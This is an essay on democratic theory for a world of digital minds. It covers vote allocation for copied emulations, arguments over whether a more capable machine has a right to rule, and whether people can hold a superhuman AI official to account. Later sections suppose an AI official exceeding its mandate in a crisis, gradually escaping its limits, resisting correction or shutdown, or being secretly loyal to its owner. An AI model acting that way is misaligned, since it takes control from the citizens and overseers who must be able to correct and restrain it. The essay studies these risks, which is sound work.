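Hanson thinks one vote per em (an emulated human brain) would work badly. Weighting votes by an em's speed seems feasible to him, but it requires intrusive monitoring. He is forecasting what might work for ems, not claiming that it would be just.

*Ideas wanted*, an early LessWrong post, asked on behalf of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute what would become of democracy in Hanson's world. One commenter raised a moral argument for weighting votes by speed, asking whether an em at ten times human speed should have ten votes because it would experience a four-year term as 40 years. The em would have more at stake, but democracies don't usually weight votes by stake. A 20-year-old will probably live under today's laws for much longer than an 80-year-old,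 and each gets one vote. Whether a fast mind deserves extra votes because it is more capable is a separate question.

The practical argument for speed weighting is that it removes the reward for copying. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, across speeds from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Suppose someone can afford to run 1,000 copies of one person at human speed. The table shows how many votes different ways of dividing this budget would bring.

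| How the holder uses the budget | One vote per mind | Speed-weighted votes | Copies share one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mind at 1,000 times human speed | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 minds at human speed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 minds at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Under one vote per mind, whoever holds the computing power gets the most votes by running as many minds as possible as slowly as possible. At a millionth of human speed, the same budget would yield a billion votes, though the storage each copy needs would eventually limit the number. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would experience about 35 hours between elections four years apart, and a 15-hour polling day would feel like 54 seconds.

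If votes are weighted by speed, the owner of a fixed computing budget can't gain votes by running more minds at a lower speed. An owner running n minds at s times human speed has n × s votes, and the budget fixes that product, so halving the speed to double the number of minds leaves the total unchanged. But the number of votes is then proportional to the owner's hardware, much as it is under proof of work.

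One commenter on *Ideas wanted* said the result would be "more power to rich people". Another replied that money already buys influence, so speed would matter only if it were cheaper than the other ways of buying it. The second commenter underrates votes. A sponsor that spends money on persuasion still has to change people's minds, but a sponsor with 51% of the hardware doesn't have to persuade anybody if the minds on its machines reliably vote as it wishes.

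Prussia had a comparable system from 1849 to 1918. It ranked voters by the tax they paid, divided them into three classes that each paid a third of the total, and gave each class an equal say in electing the lower house of parliament. Many Prussian towns chose their councils in a similar way. For some years in Essen, the head of the Krupp steel firm was the only voter in the first class, so he chose a third of the council by himself.

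Weighting votes by hardware might at least be stable. One commenter on *Ideas wanted* saw elections as a way of estimating who would win a civil war, so that the weaker side could give in without fighting. If hardware decides wars, weighting votes by it would make that estimate more accurate. The losers could then have a reason to obey, but that wouldn't make the winners' rule legitimate.

Only the shared vote keeps extra hardware from producing extra votes, and it does so only for copies. A company that wanted more votes could train a thousand slightly different minds from scratch. These minds would have no original to share a vote with, and the company has no vote of its own to divide among them. A state would need a separate rule for new minds. If it gave each one a full vote, companies could again manufacture votes, at a somewhat higher cost than by copying.

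### When does a copy become someone else?

Someone who copies herself on Monday and votes twice on Tuesday has obviously cheated. Her copy has the same memories and opinions, so dividing one vote between them seems fair. In the *Ideas wanted* discussion, a supporter of this rule pointed out that it keeps total voting power constant. If copies start with the original's opinions, the political balance shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

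Thirty years after the copying, the copy may have a different job, a different family and a different party. Identical twins start with the same genes and often the same upbringing, yet each has a full vote. Repeated copying makes the problem with splitting votes worse, because after ten rounds of doubling each member of the lineage has 1/1,024 of a vote, though none of them chose to be a copy. As another commenter observed, copy and original do not really differ for ems, so it would be arbitrary to let the original keep more.

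Hanson thinks it is unclear whether identity would fade gradually as copies diverged or change in jumps. Shulman and Bostrom are also unsure whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. In their later paper, they note that two recent copies may be more alike than one human is at 20 and at 70. We hold the 70-year-old responsible for what the 20-year-old did, so closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities too. This supports the shared vote for recent copies, but the argument weakens as their lives diverge.

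A waiting period before copies can vote might stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves, and one commenter pointed out that we already have one for children. The state would have to decide whether to measure it in calendar time or in the copy's own experience. If a copy must experience 18 years, a mind running at a thousand times human speed will qualify in under a week. If 18 calendar years are enough, a mind running at a thousandth of human speed will qualify after less than a week of experience. A state could require both, which would at least stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging again afterwards. It would not stop an organisation that was willing to wait and whose copies never changed their politics. A test of how far copies had diverged would be easy to cheat, because their maker could give them different tastes in music, for example, while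 keeping their party loyalty the same.

Merging also makes votes harder to count. If a mind splits into twelve copies and they all vote before they merge, the resulting mind remembers voting twelve times. *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons* notes that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how to count the votes of something that can split into a dozen copies and become one again, but they leave the question open.

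One proposal on *Ideas wanted* was to stop counting voters. Every conscious being would instead contribute some of its memories to an artificial representative, which would then know what it was like to be poor or to lose a child. The designers would remove duplicate memories, so a million copies with the same past would add no more than one person. But deciding which memories were duplicates would give the designers a good deal of power over what the representative cares about.

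### Who checks the speed?

Bitcoin miners can easily prove that they have done the work, but no comparable test distinguishes a mind that has lived through a thousand days from a computer that has written a thousand days of diary entries. An inspector would have to examine the mind while it was running. Hanson's warning about intrusive monitoring therefore seems right, and the monitoring would extend to voters' thoughts.

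Inspectors would also have to keep monitoring ems' speeds, because ems can change speed by moving to different hardware. Suppose an electoral office measured speeds on one day in each four-year term. An em that rented enough hardware to run at a thousand times human speed that day, and ran at human speed the rest of the term, would get a thousand votes. If the office averaged speed over the whole term, the same em would get about 1.7 votes.

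Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor privately owned computers in any case, partly to stop people from imprisoning or abusing digital minds inside them. They suggest a digital inspector that examines everything, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit. Anyone could read its source code to check what it does. Such an inspector could just as easily report how fast a mind was running, but whoever ran the inspections would effectively decide how many votes everybody had. Bostrom and Shulman add that better encryption might make some things easier to hide.

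Alternatives to speed weighting would also require monitoring. A state that divided votes among copies would have to trace every lineage, and one that limited copying would have to find secret copies. Hanson also expects such limits to need strong surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

Speed is also hard to define. An inspector could measure an emulation's speed by comparing the simulated brain with a biological one, but an AI with a different design has no human speed to compare with. If the state counted operations instead, it would reward minds that used ten times as many operations to think the same thought. If it counted experience, it would reward minds that needed a tenth of the hardware. Speed weighting removes the gain from running the same mind more slowly, but people could still gain by building minds that need less hardware.

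Many digital minds would presumably rent their hardware. If votes were weighted by speed, a provider could halve a mind's vote by running it at half speed. Republican political theorists would call this power domination even if no provider ever used it.

### What would humans keep?

If a country had 50 million human voters and enough hardware to run a billion digital minds at human speed, all copied from 1,000 people, the humans' share of the vote would depend almost entirely on how votes were allotted.

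| Rule | Digital votes | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind, at human speed | 1 billion | 4.8% |
| One vote per mind, at a thousandth of human speed | 1 trillion | 0.005% |
| Speed-weighted votes | 1 billion | 4.8% |
| Copies of each person share one vote | 1,000 | 99.998% |

Humans would be a small minority under speed weighting, and their share would shrink with every new data centre. Under the shared vote, each copy would have a millionth of a vote, so humans would have almost complete control of a population 20 times their own. If the copies had been alive for decades, it would be hard to call that political equality.

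The timing of elections would also cause conflict. Hanson expects the typical em to be a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed. A four-year term would feel like 4,000 years to a kilo-em. For it to vote every four years by its own clock, there would have to be a general election every 35 hours, too often for most humans to follow the campaigns.

In a talk on his book, Hanson said retired humans could live off their capital, which would grow rapidly with the economy. But capital depends on property law, which the digital majority could change. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might do very well with a tiny share of a vastly richer economy. They suggest that 0.01% of all resources could be over 90% as good for humans as having everything. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they don't explain this figure. Shulman and Bostrom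 presumably mean that extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. Humans would still need some way to keep their 0.01%.

One option is to give humans a special privilege. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to how societies protect minorities with expensive needs, such as disabled people, but they worry that it could resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* adds that few people object when a government pays disabled citizens more, so paying humans a higher basic income than digital minds need not be unfair discrimination. This argument works for money because people's needs differ, but it doesn't carry over to votes, since democracies don't give disabled citizens extra votes.

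Humans could have a veto instead of extra votes. Belgium requires some laws to win a majority among both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking members of its parliament, and a society of humans and digital minds could likewise require a majority in each group. Neither group could then change property law alone. But digital minds could also block laws that humans want, and the state would still have to decide how to count votes among the digital minds.

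Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans. They answer the objection that nobody should engineer a child's desires by saying that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and might as well choose good ones. But the plan still manufactures voters who will support a cause, which is the technique that caused the problem. Humans would also be relying on the good character of their rulers, like the slave with the kind master.

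### Is it fair to limit copying?

The other way to preserve equal votes is to restrict the creation of minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring creators to post a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs, or having the state issue a limited number of permits. A bond protects the welfare system but does little to protect elections, because a rich sponsor could post bonds for a million minds. A quota protects elections better, as long as nobody can buy up other people's permits.

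Such limits seem fair by Shulman and Bostrom's test if we would accept them for humans with the garden-debris machine. The comparison is persuasive for large numbers of copies but weaker for someone who wants only one, since most of us would object to a state that forbade a couple to have even one child. Commenters on *Ideas wanted* disagreed sharply about this. One thought that unrestricted copying would fill the solar system with copies of a single self-satisfied man from Alaska, and another said it would be hell to live in a world that didn't let him copy himself.

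Enforcement is the hardest part, because a copy made illegally is still a mind. One commenter predicted that either unlicensed copies without votes would become a huge majority, or a government would brutally hunt down illegal copies that it would have to give full rights once they existed. Bostrom and Shulman would consider limiting the political power of copies from illegal mass replication, even though those copies have the same moral status as anyone else. This would remove the incentive to make them, but it would penalize minds that did nothing wrong. Many countries once treated children born outside marriage similarly, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court called it "illogical and unjust" to condemn an infant for its parents' conduct.

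A different commenter wanted to punish anyone who made an illegal copy of themselves by transferring their property, vote and other rights to the copy. This seems fairer, and it would deter most people. But if someone made a hundred copies before being caught, each copy would get only a hundredth of a vote and of an income, which might be too little to live on.

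## Does greater capability give anyone a right to rule?

Giving more votes to whoever runs the most hardware would be easier to defend if the extra votes went to better judges. Arguments for unequal political power have appealed to good judgement since Plato. The strongest version goes roughly like this:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some agents find the better decisions more reliably than others do.
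3. Governments owe people good decisions, because they force people to live with the results.
4. So the agents who find the better decisions most reliably have a right to make them.

Anyone who complains that a minister is incompetent assumes that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. Many democrats have tried, unconvincingly, to deny one of these assumptions in order to reject the argument that greater capability gives a right to rule. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy*, some say that answers to political questions are only personal preferences, and others say that everyone knows the answers about equally well.

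A very capable machine would make these replies even harder to believe. Suppose a machine has predicted the effects of thousands of laws over twenty years, far more accurately than any person or ministry, and nobody disputes its record. Should the people it outperforms still be able to overrule it?

### Plato, Mill and Brennan

In the *Republic*, Plato compared a democratic city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation, and they call the one real navigator a useless stargazer. Plato's solution was to train philosophers in mathematics and argument, have them serve in junior offices, and make them rule once they reached 50. Henwood (1979), in *Of Philosophers, Kings and Technocrats*, reduces the reasoning to three claims: there is moral knowledge, having it qualifies someone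 to rule, and so those who have it are entitled to rule. The last claim does not follow from the first two, since a hospital may have twenty surgeons who are qualified to run it without any of them having a right to the job.

*Provisionality in Plato's Ideal State* points out that Plato's rulers had to have glimpsed the Form of the Good, the perfect standard by which he thought we should judge everything else. Good forecasts would not have been enough for him, because the forecasting machine's ability to predict what laws will do is different from knowledge of what they ought to do.

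In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued for giving able people more votes rather than all the power. He thought everyone should have a voice, but not an equal one. People may decide matters that concern only themselves, however foolishly. But national affairs concern everyone, so when people disagree, somebody's opinion has to give way, and Mill thought the worse judgement should give way to the better. He proposed extra votes for graduates, members of the professions and people who had succeeded in skilled or managerial work for about three years. Anyone, however poor, could also earn them by passing a voluntary examination.

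Many interpreters have read Mill's plural voting scheme as a temporary measure until education spread. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill meant it to be permanent, and his text supports this, because he calls equal voting "in principle wrong". Britain long had a similar system, in which graduates of its universities could vote for separate university members of parliament, usually as well as in their home constituency. Parliament abolished these seats in 1948.

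Mill set two limits on plural voting. People with fewer votes must be able to understand why others have more, and see that the reason is fair. The favoured class must also never be able to outvote everybody else. The second limit would not restrain a machine much. In a country with 50 million human voters, it would allow one machine almost 50 million votes. Even with 20 million, the machine would win any contest in which just over 30% of the humans sided with it.

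In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan starts from what governments owe people and compares an electorate to a jury. A defendant has a right not to lose her freedom because the jurors ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to have policies imposed on them by voters who know nothing about those policies. The remedies he considers include a test for voters, extra votes for the well informed, and an expert council that could veto laws but not make them.

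### What makes the expert a boss?

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that this gives those people authority over the rest of us. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. He objects to this inference, not its premises, so he can grant that governments owe people good decisions.

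Estlund also requires authority to have a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, do not count as qualified, but many merely mistaken views do. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that even if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, they would not be legitimate bosses over everyone else, and the same goes for economists. He thinks democracy can meet the requirement because it works somewhat like a jury trial. Qualified people can agree that a jury does better than chance, and its verdicts bind us even when they are wrong.

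Critics doubt there is a principled way to separate qualified views from disqualified ones. Brennan has a different reply, quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He claims that incompetent voters have no right to exercise power over others, just as a defendant may object to an incompetent juror without nominating a replacement. He says he is not claiming that experts are entitled to power.

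Brennan's reply avoids the fallacy, but it supports rule by a superior machine only if human voters fall below an acceptable standard. The existence of a better judge does not show that they do, just as a competent juror does not become incompetent because someone cleverer is available. Standards can rise, though. Bleeding patients was accepted practice in 1800, but a doctor would lose her licence for it today. If machines made much better government available, people might likewise come to see ordinary voters as incompetent.

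Even a large, proven gap in capability doesn't refute Estlund's basic point, because a perfect forecasting record doesn't settle who should decide. Its effect on his acceptability requirement depends on what the record proves. If all qualified people agreed that the machine was better at every political question, including the moral ones, it would be harder to see which of them could reject its rule on grounds of competence. But accurate forecasts would not produce this agreement. A country could use them to learn how much growth it would lose by keeping its remote villages alive, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether the villages are worth that loss.

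### Recognising an expert

In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Viehoff thinks we can reject rule by experts without Estlund's requirement. He first asks why anyone should obey an expert. Even if experts deserve respect, we could show it without obeying them, by listening carefully or giving them a prize. A better reason is that obeying an expert makes up for our own mistakes, but this works only if we can recognise the expert more reliably than we can answer the question ourselves.

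A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a citizen answers a question correctly with probability s and an expert does so with probability e. The citizen has a probability q of picking the real expert and otherwise obeys an impostor, who is always wrong. Obeying then helps only if

q × e > s, or q > s / e.

Suppose a citizen is right 60% of the time, a real expert is right 90% of the time, and impostors are always wrong. Following a supposed expert is better than relying on the citizen's own judgment only if the citizen picks the real expert more than two-thirds of the time. Even a perfect expert lowers that threshold only to 60%. If impostors are right 40% of the time, the threshold for a perfect expert falls to one-third.

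Political authority also requires most citizens to pick the same expert, because the law binds everyone. Viehoff doubts they would. A person who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, so people with different opinions about leather can agree on a good shoemaker. Moral judgement has no such separate test. People can only check someone's moral record against their own considered views, so those with different views will pick different experts.

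Citizens could instead judge expertise by credentials, such as titles or degrees. But when credentials bring power and money, people have a reason to acquire them without the expertise, and the rulers who benefit have little reason to correct the problem. A machine's score on a public test could be just as misleading, since its developers could train it to score well without making it wiser.

If a machine had an undisputed forecasting record, nearly everyone could recognise it as the best forecaster, which would solve much of this problem for forecasting. The record would not make people agree on a moral expert, so Viehoff's argument is fairly secure for now. But he admits that it depends on how much people disagree and how well they can judge one another. If either changed, the argument could fail.

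### Dahl's guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by an elite with superior knowledge and virtue "guardianship". In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he wrote that guardians would need technical knowledge, moral knowledge and the will to pursue the public good, and he doubted that any group had all three. His objection challenges the premise that some agents reliably make better decisions, at least across everything a government does.

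In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko identifies three arguments in Dahl's work: ordinary people are no less competent than an elite in moral matters, an elite would not act on moral truth unless controlled by the people, and only the people can say who the elite are. Shaveko rejects all three and concludes that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills that governing requires.

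The forecasting machine would refute Dahl's doubts about technical knowledge. It would also weaken his doubts about moral knowledge if it could explain moral questions in ways that people on every side found illuminating. His argument about control is harder to answer. A machine might lack the motives that lead human rulers to seek luxury or give jobs to relatives, but its behaviour while people can ignore its advice may be a poor guide to how it would behave if they had to obey it.

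Mill had the same worry about any group with complete power, including the educated. He wrote that such rulers "have no longer need of the arms of reason", because they can do what they want. He thought the best position for any class was to be strong enough to make reason prevail but not strong enough to prevail against it. A machine with a right to decide everything would exceed that limit from the start.

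### Can a crowd beat the best judge?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that many ordinary people with different perspectives can judge better than a few experts. She too disputes the premise about reliability, but her reason is that the whole group may be the most reliable judge.

Part of her case rests on an equation about averages. For any set of guesses,

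the group's squared error = the average squared error − the diversity of the guesses,

where diversity is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose three people estimate the cost of a bridge that will in fact cost 100 million. Their average guess is 95 million.

| Guess (millions) | Squared error | Squared distance from 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 1,225 |
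| 90 | 100 | 25 |
| 135 | 1,225 | 1,600 |
| Average | 975 | 950 |

The group's squared error is 975 − 950, or 25, so it is wrong by 5 million, while its best member is wrong by 10 million. But the equation guarantees only that a group does at least as well as its members do on average, not that it beats the best of them. If a machine guessed 101 million, it would easily beat the group. Averaging its guess equally with the three people's guesses would give an error of 3.5 million, so they would do better to copy the machine.

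Landemore also relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while a more varied group usually includes someone who sees a way forward. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem does not support the political conclusions people draw from it.

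Rost notes that Landemore's argument assumes people share the same basic way of thinking, and does not cover an agent whose abilities are of a different kind. Citizens would add nothing to the machine's solutions if it could find every step that any of them could find, but they might still add a lot if it missed steps that they would catch. Nobody knows which would be true, so Landemore's conclusion is uncertain when the gap in ability is very large.

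Landemore's argument from diversity may not support rule by citizens. A dozen machines with different designs might outperform both a single machine and a human parliament, in which case her reasoning would support a council of machines. Citizens do know things about their own lives that no expert does. John Dewey wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches. That is a good reason for rulers to consult citizens, but not obviously a reason to give citizens the final decision, unless rulers who don't need votes soon stop consulting them.

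### What else do governments owe people?

Several defenders of democracy argue that governments owe people more than good decisions. They can accept every claim about the machine's ability and still deny that it has a right to rule.

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) starts from what he calls intrinsic equality, the principle that each person's good counts as much as anyone else's. This moral judgement doesn't depend on people having equal ability. He imagines a Citizen Jones who proposes that the government should always put Jones's interests first. Other people would have no reason to accept this, even if Jones were a genius.

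Intrinsic equality does not by itself entitle everyone to a vote, because a benevolent machine could weigh each person's good equally without consulting anyone. Dahl therefore also argued that no group of adults is so clearly better qualified that it should have final authority over everyone else. This part of his case depends on competence, so the machine would weaken it.

Christiano's case for equal votes depends less on the ruler's ability. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people tend to see the interests of others through their own, so anyone without a say will probably lose out. A machine might be less biased than a human elite, but Christiano also wants people to be able to recognise that they are being treated as equals. Rost points out that they might be unable to tell whether a vastly more capable ruler was treating them this way, even if it was. On Christiano's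 view, a wider gap in capability could therefore weaken the machine's claim to rule.

In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), Viehoff makes a separate argument, based on equality, that people who relate as equals don't let differences in power shape how they deal with each other. For example, if one of two friends always chose where they went on holiday because she was better at choosing, they might have better holidays, but they would no longer be equals in planning them, however much better she was at it.

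Estlund thinks defenders of such views still have to address competence. He compares the claim against being ruled by others with the right against paternalism, which is the right not to have your choices overridden for your own good. Most of us think this right has limits. For example, a nurse may stop a delirious patient from pulling out a drip. Perhaps the claim against being ruled has similar limits.

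But the nurse may intervene only because the patient is delirious. She has no right to run the life of a patient with a clear mind, however much wiser she is. A large gap in capability therefore doesn't defeat the arguments from equality unless people also become unable to make reasonable political decisions at all. That could happen if machines made the world so complicated that people no longer understood what they were voting on.

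### When it makes sense to obey a better judge

Joseph Raz's service conception offers the best argument for basing authority on superior ability. It holds that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's two conditions. People must act better on those reasons by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement. Getting the answer right on the question at hand must also matter more than deciding for themselves.

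When both conditions hold, the authority's instruction replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well can obey the ban even if she has no opinion about inflatable toys.

Aircraft collision avoidance is a case where Raz's conditions support obeying a machine. On 1 July 2002, two planes were heading towards each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. A human controller told the first crew to descend, and they followed his instruction. The planes collided, and 71 people died. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system when a controller contradicts it.

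Pilots already have good reason to avoid a collision, and in the last few seconds the collision-avoidance system is better than they are at working out how. Nobody thinks pilots lose something important by not deciding this themselves. The system also fails if either crew second-guesses it, so its instruction has to replace their judgement instead of being one more thing to consider.

Suppose a far more capable system tells a town in a flood-prone valley to move, correctly predicting that the river will destroy a third of the houses within 30 years. The residents could stay if they built a high wall, but it would be expensive and would cut them off from the river. On the night of a flood, they should take the road the system tells them to. They should also believe its forecast when they decide whether to move. But Raz's second condition probably fails for the decision itself, because it matters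 that people choose for themselves whether to give up their streets and their parents' graves. Dahl gives one reason it matters when he asks how people can be responsible for decisions they can't control.

A larger gap in ability makes it easier to meet Raz's condition about acting better, provided people can check the system's record, but it doesn't help meet the condition about deciding for oneself. Placani adds that people may have no common scale for comparing getting something right with deciding it themselves, so they may be unable to tell whether an authority is legitimate, which is why the town's decision is difficult.

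On Raz's account, authority can also vary by person and subject. A system could have authority over pilots but not farmers, or over a beginner but not an expert with equal knowledge. Governments, by contrast, claim authority over nearly everyone on nearly everything. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's condition that people act better by obeying fails to capture what makes even a democratic government legitimate. The service conception could justify obeying a capable machine on many separate questions without giving it a right to rule.

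A society can use superior judgement in other ways. Viehoff rejects the claim that we must obey people because they are experts. He accepts a modest version of the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from somewhere else, since voters may reasonably prefer an able candidate. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and argue that a well-functioning representative democracy can itself produce rule by more competent people while avoiding the usual objections to epistocracy. Voters could use the forecasting machine in a similar way, by electing a party that promised to follow its advice and removing that party if they disliked the results.

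### Owning a capable machine

The ruler considered so far has been a machine with excellent judgement. In practice, the people who own such machines might govern instead. Writers often fail to distinguish these cases. Nizov (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Influence on Structure of Power*, warns that AI could concentrate authority in "knowledge elites or autonomous systems", but someone who merely owns an autonomous system fits neither category.

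The argument at the start of this section supports giving power to agents who reliably make good decisions. Owning compute is not evidence that someone does so. If owning compute were enough to give someone a right to rule, they could buy or sell that right without any change in their judgement. Speed-weighted voting has the same weakness, because running faster does not improve a mind's judgement.

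Even the classic defenders of unequal power rejected wealth as the basis for it. Plato asked what would happen if ships chose their captains by wealth and turned away a poor man who was the better navigator. He also forbade the rulers of his ideal city to own private property or handle gold and silver. Mill called extra votes for property "supremely odious" because who gets rich depends so much more on accident than on merit. But he admitted that property was a rough sign of education, and he was willing to let some owners keep the second vote they already had until a better test existed.

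Building a successful AI company often takes unusual ability, but the ability to raise money and hire engineers is different from the ability to judge what a country should do about pensions. Many owners of compute also simply inherited or bought their shares.

If the owner would decide well by consulting the machine, the good judgement comes from the machine, and anyone else who could consult it would decide equally well. An elected legislature, for example, could rent it. The owner's control adds only the power to choose which questions to ask, when to ignore the answers and whose interests to serve. The machine's record doesn't show that the owner would make those choices well.

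The two cases overlap if a machine that appears to govern alone is secretly loyal to its owner. Its forecasts could be excellent, but it would use them to make the decisions its owner considers good. Citizens would then have to judge the owner as well as the machine, because the owner would have settled the moral questions that citizens disagree about.

An owner with good political judgement can demonstrate it the same way as anybody else. Mill's examination was open to the poorest person in the country, and in most democracies elections are too, at least formally.

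## Can people hold to account a power whose reasoning they cannot follow?

Democracies already give a good deal of power to bodies whose reasoning most citizens can't follow, and they keep some control over those bodies in other ways. Few people could explain why a central bank raised interest rates by half a point instead of a quarter, though they pay the higher mortgage costs that follow. Few could check a supreme court's reading of a tax statute. Would those controls still work on a machine far more capable than anyone overseeing it?

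### How a legislature controls a central bank

The British government sets the Bank of England a target of 2% inflation. A committee of nine people votes on interest rates, and the Bank publishes how each member voted. Members serve fixed terms and answer questions in Parliament. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor must write a public letter explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, people could see that the Bank had missed its target without understanding its economic models. The figure came from the national statistics office rather than from the Bank itself.

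Under this arrangement, ordinary citizens need to know only the target and the result. Members of Parliament need to know enough to question the governor, and they can hire economists to help them.

In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions for handing power to independent agencies such as central banks. He argues that a better reason than expertise is that some policies work only if people trust the government to stick to them. Politicians facing an election are tempted to cut interest rates for a quick boom, whereas officials who never face one can build a reputation for keeping inflation low. Expertise is not a good enough reason, he argues, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician.

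Tucker would delegate to an agency only where the public broadly agrees on the goal and the job involves no big choices about values or about who gets what, so he would leave tax and social security to politicians. He wants the legislature to set an objective clear enough to monitor, and the agency to publish the principles it will follow when it uses its discretion. Politicians should also decide in advance what happens if an emergency pushes the agency to the limits of its powers. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, adds that the legislature must plan how it will monitor the agency and must object publicly if the agency fails.

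Many agencies don't meet these conditions. The US Federal Communications Commission must serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", which hardly any decision would clearly violate. Bank supervision is what Tucker calls a "trust us" regime, because supervisors keep what they know about each bank secret and legislators may learn of a failure in supervision only after a bank collapses.

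By these standards, a machine might be allowed to set interest rates but not to redesign pensions, even if it were very good at both.

### Six tests for a superhuman official

Rost argues that controls like these depend on cognitive comparability, the rough parity of mental capacity that most political theory assumes. To show this, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or replace it, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system is trying to do its job.

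Rost puts this imaginary official through six tests, after trying each one on an existing institution.

| Test | Existing institution | Result for the superhuman official |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS, a risk-scoring program for criminal courts | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
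| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: can the governed contest and restrain it? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | The EU's "yellow card" | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience: can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

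In an emergency, the Roman Senate could give a dictator full power for up to six months. Cincinnatus, the usual example, defeated the enemy in 458 BC and resigned after 16 days in office. Rost thinks the office worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his peers, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't.

The EU's yellow card procedure lets national parliaments object that a proposed law would do something better left to member states. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to strike, enough to force the European Commission to review it. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because member governments didn't support it. Rost expects the limits on a superhuman official to erode in three ways. Legislatures would lawfully hand it one task after another because it did them so well. In a crisis,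 it might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards. And the problems it handled would have no clear boundaries.

Rost counts four failures as structural, meaning they would persist however people built the system. The official does not necessarily pass the other two tests. Nobody has shown how to keep such a capable system correctable, and Rost calls that failure "contingent" only because researchers might still find a way. Since Rost rejects a proposal that fails any one test, the number of failures matters less than which ones people could fix. Several systems that checked one another might fix the lack of resilience, for example, but Rost analyses only a single system.

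### Hidden reasoning and reasoning beyond human understanding

Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when sentencing if they were warned about its limits. Its developer kept the method secret, so the defendant who brought the case couldn't examine it. But COMPAS is a simple statistical model by today's standards, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers given very little information.

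Rost uses COMPAS to distinguish hidden reasoning from reasoning that humans cannot understand. A court order can reveal a trade secret, and better tools may reveal what goes on inside an AI system. But if the steps are too hard for any human to follow, seeing all of them would not help. Rost thinks only reasoning that humans cannot understand makes it structurally impossible for a government to be legitimate.

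Much of the harm from automated government so far has come from reasoning that was simple but hidden. From the mid-2010s, the Australian scheme Robodebt took people's yearly income, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits office. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average was A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden that amount each fortnight while claiming. The government sent out huge numbers of false debt notices before conceding in court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis.

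*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power are using it legitimately and have a right to it. Suppose a town secretly picks 100 residents at random to fine people for dropping litter, and keeps no record of whom it picked. When one of them orders you to pick something up, you cannot tell her from an impostor. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority.

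To meet this requirement, officials must be able to say which rule an AI system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike and who authorised it. Robodebt would have failed on the first of these. Officials don't have to explain the mathematics inside the system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) agrees that people need reasons they can understand, and that giving such reasons doesn't require dissecting every output.

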